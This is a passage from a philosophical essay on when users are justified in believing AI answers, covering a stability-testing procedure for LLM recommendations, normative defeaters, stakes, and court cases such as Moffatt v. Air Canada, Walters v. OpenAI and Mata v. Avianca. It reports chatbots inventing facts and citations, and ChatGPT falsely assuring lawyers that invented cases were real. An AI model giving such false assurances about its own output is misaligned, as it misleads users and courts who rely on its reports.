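In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) turn this kind of testing into a procedure. They study advice that has no readily checkable right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. They define "epistemic warrant" as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation is supported, which is narrower than warrant in the philosophical sense. Their definition draws on theories of safety by Sosa and Timothy Williamson, and on the idea that a belief has better standing if it would hold up in circumstances further from the actual ones.

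The procedure records a model's recommendation and then runs four sets of tests. A second model writes most of the altered questions. A single reversal fails a set, and the first failure determines the category.

| What changes | Example | Category if the recommendation reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| **The wording** | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
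| **The case becomes narrower** | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| **The case becomes broader or shifts** | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four sets receives "strong warrant". Vardi and Sedoc tried the procedure with seven models on 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received no warrant on 25 questions and strong warrant on 36. Those of the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B received no warrant on 81 and strong warrant on 15.

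Some answers changed under testing even though the models had stated complete confidence in them. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, two models gave their confidence as 100%, but both changed their recommendation when asked again. A reversal is not always a fault. A model may vary between two options because they are about equally good. And if a recommendation reverses for engineering students, the user learns to settle that detail before relying on it.

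Vardi and Sedoc had no answer key, so they compared the categories with the judgments of 20 to 22 people on each question. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. This suggests that the procedure measures something beyond one model's habits. But people can agree on a falsehood or disagree about something fairly clear. The participants split 14 to 8, for example, on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

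Stability also does not show that an answer is true. Vardi and Sedoc warn that every recommendation from a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant, and that repeated testing will not remove a systematic error or bias. In Tran's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave wrong answers to 81 trivia questions and was still wrong when asked again. Further repetition corrected two of the errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran supplied the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing, but a user who needs to ask the question cannot supply that answer.

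## When is a user at fault for believing a wrong answer?

Ben posts his form in March, and the pension office writes back that it is late. Nothing he had read or remembered suggested that the translation was wrong. But his neighbour reads the language, and he never asked her. If he should have asked, he seems to be at fault, though it is unclear whether the fault is in his belief or only in how he formed it.

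### Evidence you should have had

An ordinary defeater is something the user has learned, such as a neighbour's remark or a report that chatbots invent things. In a 2008 book on testimony, Jennifer Lackey also recognises *normative defeaters*, which are doubts or beliefs that a person ought to have but does not. Suppose Chloe's translator displays a banner reading "Poor results for this language", and she scrolls past it without looking. She ought to have doubts about the deadline but has none. If normative defeaters can remove justification, she has lost hers, even though she reasoned well from everything she noticed.

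In *Should have known*, Goldberg (2017) argues that people sometimes should have known a fact even though their evidence at the time did not put them in a position to know it. This happens when someone else legitimately expects them to be informed, they could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact, and they don't know it. Goldberg thinks shared practices can create such expectations. For example, a patient can expect her doctor to know that a regulator has withdrawn a drug, even if she has no evidence about what this doctor reads.

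Ben may fail this test. The office told him the deadline in writing and probably expects him to know it. If that expectation is legitimate, he should have known the deadline, however good his translator was. He could reply that an office has no right to expect this when it writes to people in a language they can't read.

Simion (2024), in *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, objects that social expectations are too weak a basis for judging beliefs, because some social norms are bad. If everyone at a firm trusts the translator and nobody expects anyone to check it, an employee who never checks breaches no expectation, but that hardly makes her beliefs any better.

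Other critics think normative defeat confuses good belief with good inquiry. Conee and Feldman hold that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has, however they got that evidence. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes their conclusion from 1985: "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions." On this view, someone who tells Ben that he should have asked his neighbour is criticising his failure to ask, not the conclusion he drew from the evidence he had.

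This seems to reward people for avoiding evidence. Someone who suspects that a letter in her drawer would refute her favourite theory could stay justified in believing the theory by never opening the letter. Conee and Feldman can reply that her suspicion is itself evidence against the theory. But that reply doesn't cover the case of Chloe and the banner, because Chloe suspects nothing.

Defenders of normative defeat have to say whether Ana's belief is justified, since she didn't ask anyone either. If failing to ask is enough to remove justification, hardly any belief would be justified, because people could nearly always check more than they do. If missing evidence removes justification only when it would have contradicted the belief, Ben loses his justification and Ana keeps hers, which is the same awkward result that Goldman's second condition gave.

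*Against normative defeat* (2021) argues against normative defeat, whether its supporters explain it as a breach of duty or as a malfunction in the person's thinking. *Normative expectations in epistemology* favours normative defeat without claiming to have vindicated it. It argues that dismissing normative expectations has more serious consequences than many philosophers realise, because people have them of one another in so many situations.

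If Ben should have asked his neighbour, both sides can agree that he was wrong not to. They disagree about whether this counts against his belief or only against his conduct. To decide whether he is at fault at all, we need to know when a user ought to check.

### Stakes and role

Suppose Ben can reasonably put the risk of a wrong deadline at 2%. Missing the deadline would cost him £3,000 in pension payments, and a professional translator charges £40. His expected loss without a check is £60 (2% of £3,000), so the fee is worth paying. If he stood to lose only £500, the expected loss would be £10, and he could reasonably decide not to hire the translator. But checking with a second AI translator would take him only about a minute, and if that caught even half of such mistakes, it would save him £5 on average. So he may have good reason to make a quick check even when an expensive one isn't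 worth the money.

Chloe should do the same calculation with the same numbers. Her real risk is much higher than 2%, but nothing she knows gives her a reason to use a higher figure.

Some philosophers think that stakes also affect what a person knows, a view called *pragmatic encroachment*. Jason Stanley adapts an example from Keith DeRose in which a woman wants to deposit a cheque at her bank. She remembers that it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she decides to come back on Saturday instead of queuing on Friday. If nothing depends on the delay, she seems to know the bank will be open. If she has a large bill to pay by Monday, she seems not to know until she checks, although her evidence is the same.

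Opponents reply that equal evidence gives equal justification, and that the bill only changes what it is sensible to do. This again distinguishes good belief from good conduct. On their view, Ben could be justified in believing that the form is due after 1 March and still be foolish to act on it with £3,000 at stake.

A professional role also raises the standard. When a lawyer or doctor relies on a wrong answer, the loss often falls on a client or patient who could not have checked it. Professionals tend to have the training and tools to check answers easily, and others depend on them to do so. A judge is entitled to expect that the lawyer who signed a brief knows the cases in it exist, so a lawyer who cites an invented case is a clear example of someone who should have known the answer was wrong.

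### Three cases

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, in a reply quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

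Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the link, but the tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot. The airline had not explained why customers should double-check one part of its website against another, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded damages of $650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares.

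A customer who opened the link would have found the company contradicting itself. This would have been a good reason to phone the airline, but not to assume that the page was right. Moffatt did phone Air Canada that day and learned the approximate price of the reduced fare, but there was no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after travel.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot's technology, so the decision does not identify it. The conversation also took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat someone who had heard that language models make things up but relied on one anyway.

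In May 2025, a Georgia court decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that the radio host Mark Walters brought over a false answer from ChatGPT. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights group's lawsuit. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and it replied that it could not open documents online. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary saying that Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was false.

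The court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning that a user who knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and who had seen repeated disclaimers, "would not have believed the output was stating 'actual facts'" without trying to verify it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters admitted suffering no damage.

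Riehl had received two warnings, one much stronger than the other. OpenAI's terms of use said that ChatGPT sometimes gets facts wrong, which applies to everything it produces. The message that it could not open the link was stronger because it applied to this summary in particular, and even a program that almost never made mistakes could not have summarised a document it had no access to. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint. He had such strong reasons to doubt this summary that he hardly needed the general disclaimer, so the case doesn't show what a disclaimer could do alone.

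In the best-known case involving lawyers, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger said that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyers, the two mentioned earlier, cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. This was hardly a check, because a model that can invent a case can just as easily give a false assurance that the case is real.

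The federal judge in New York fined the passenger's two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for acting in bad faith, not simply for believing ChatGPT. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers stood by the cases after others had questioned them. The airline's lawyers had reported that they could not find the cases, and when the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had generated. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but he held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. When the passenger's lawyers filed those texts, they had an ordinary defeater as well as a professional duty to check.

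### Later rulings

Courts have continued to penalise lawyers for invented citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. His case shows that a court can find a professional at fault and still treat him leniently because of his circumstances. In New York, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

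In Germany, firms have argued that users know not to believe a chatbot. One of these firms offers beauty treatments and belongs to two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot on its website falsely told people that the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles on the same site, which were correct.

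The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this in May 2026. It held that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the company would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to customers if they generally distrusted such answers. The court cited no studies, but the experiments in which people were too confident in AI answers give its view some support. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the ruling is consistent with *Moffatt* and that the court allowed an appeal.

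Two weeks later, a Munich court ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. One overview began with "yes" and linked two publishing companies to scams and subscription traps. It had confused them with other firms, and none of the pages it cited made that connection. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied in LG München I (2026) that a publisher is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview could be understood on its own and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it.

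The order is only a preliminary injunction, and Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). Techdirt also cites a Pew Research Center finding that people are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. The links below the summary let users check it, but the summary probably made them less likely to do so.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the German courts converging on the view that firms must answer for what their systems generate, and lists similar rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg in 2025. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a contrary Berlin decision, made four days after the Munich one. The Berlin court thought users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and it declined to treat them as the search engine's own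 commercial statements. Its case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, which may explain part of the difference, but the two courts still disagreed about what an ordinary user takes a summary to be.

American law is less settled. DLA Piper knew of no US decision like *Moffatt* as of June 2026. In July, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation claim over false accusations that he says came from Google's chatbot Bard. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

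### Why the outcomes are compatible

*Moffatt* is mostly consistent with the other two cases of 2023 to 2025 when the details are considered, even though the customer did not have to check the answer and the journalist and the lawyers did.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | *Mata* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who offered the answer** | An airline, about its own fares | A general chatbot | A general chatbot |
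| **What the user knew** | Nothing that cast doubt on the answer | ChatGPT could not open the document and had invented things before | The other side could not find the cases |
| **Easiest check** | Open the link | Read the complaint | Look up the cases |
| **Role** | Customer | Journalist | Lawyer addressing a court |
| **Result** | Reliance was reasonable | Belief without checking would have been unreasonable | $5,000 fine |

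All of these users could have checked within minutes, and Moffatt's check was the easiest. So a user is not at fault just for skipping an easy check. The ease matters when the user also has a reason to check. The message that ChatGPT could not open the link gave Riehl a reason. The lawyers had one as soon as their opponents questioned the cases, and their role required them to check even before that.

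It matters who gave the answer, because a company is normally a good source on its own rules. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares, the same false answer would have given him much less reason to buy a ticket. If Riehl had read the embezzlement claim on the gun-rights group's own website, he would have had good reason to take it seriously.

The cases are also compatible because they involved different legal questions. *Moffatt* concerned whether an airline should pay for a customer's loss, *Walters* whether the words could count as a statement of fact about someone, and *Mata* whether lawyers had met their duties to a court. None of these questions is the same as whether a belief was justified.

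Legal reasonableness is probably closest to subjective justification, since it depends largely on what a person in the user's position could be expected to know. It is little evidence of objective justification. The tribunal in *Moffatt* neither had nor needed figures on how often the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot had given false answers to half of all customers, relying on it could have been just as reasonable in law, even though its answers would have been unreliable.

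Legal responsibility can also differ from whether a belief was justified, because courts have to decide who should bear a loss. In the Munich case, the publishers that the overview had wrongly accused brought the claim, and Google could be liable without being at fault. The court could therefore hold Google responsible without deciding whether anyone who believed the overview was justified. A lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations neglects a duty even if every case is real and she had excellent grounds for trusting her research tool.

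Both the firm and the user can be legally at fault. A 2025 California law bars firms from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but DLA Piper explains that they can still present evidence that others, including the person harmed, were partly to blame ("comparative fault"). A court could therefore find that both a chatbot's operator and its customer were careless.

### Can one disclaimer cover every answer?

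Many chatbots carry a notice saying that they can make mistakes. If such a notice defeated the justification for every answer, firms would be offering answers that nobody who read the notice could justifiably believe without further support. The Munich court made a similar point against Google, saying that an AI Overview would be much less useful if people had to treat it as unreliable and check every link themselves.

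A notice that appears under every answer, right or wrong, can inform users about the chatbot as a whole, but it cannot help them decide which answers to doubt.

Authors often make the same admission about their books. In 1965 the philosopher D. C. Makinson described a writer who believes every statement in his book but says in the preface that it is bound to contain errors. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 5%. The writer is right to expect a mistake somewhere, but his readers can still be confident of any particular statement. A general admission of error is therefore compatible with justified belief in each answer, as long as errors are rare.

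But a chatbot's errors may not be rare, and the usual notice doesn't include an error rate. The same notice could appear under both Ana's translator and Chloe's. A disclaimer stating that errors were sufficiently common could defeat justification for believing every answer, however confidently the firm advertised its product. "Can make mistakes" is vaguer. Like the warnings most users have already heard, it matters mainly to people who have no good experience to weigh against it.

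The legal force of disclaimers is also uncertain. Eric Goldman points out that if notices like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in suing over hallucinations. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media-law site Inforrm a year after *Walters*, thinks courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to rely on AI without checking it. It might be reasonable for a court to do so, because how readers understand a statement matters in defamation law. For justification, the reason people check less also matters. Those who check less because they have seen that the answers are usually right have evidence to set against the disclaimer, unlike those who have merely stopped noticing it.

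More specific notices would help users more and leave them with less excuse. If the notice under Ben's translation had said that the program sometimes confuses "before" and "after" in this language, he would have had a good reason to knock on his neighbour's door.
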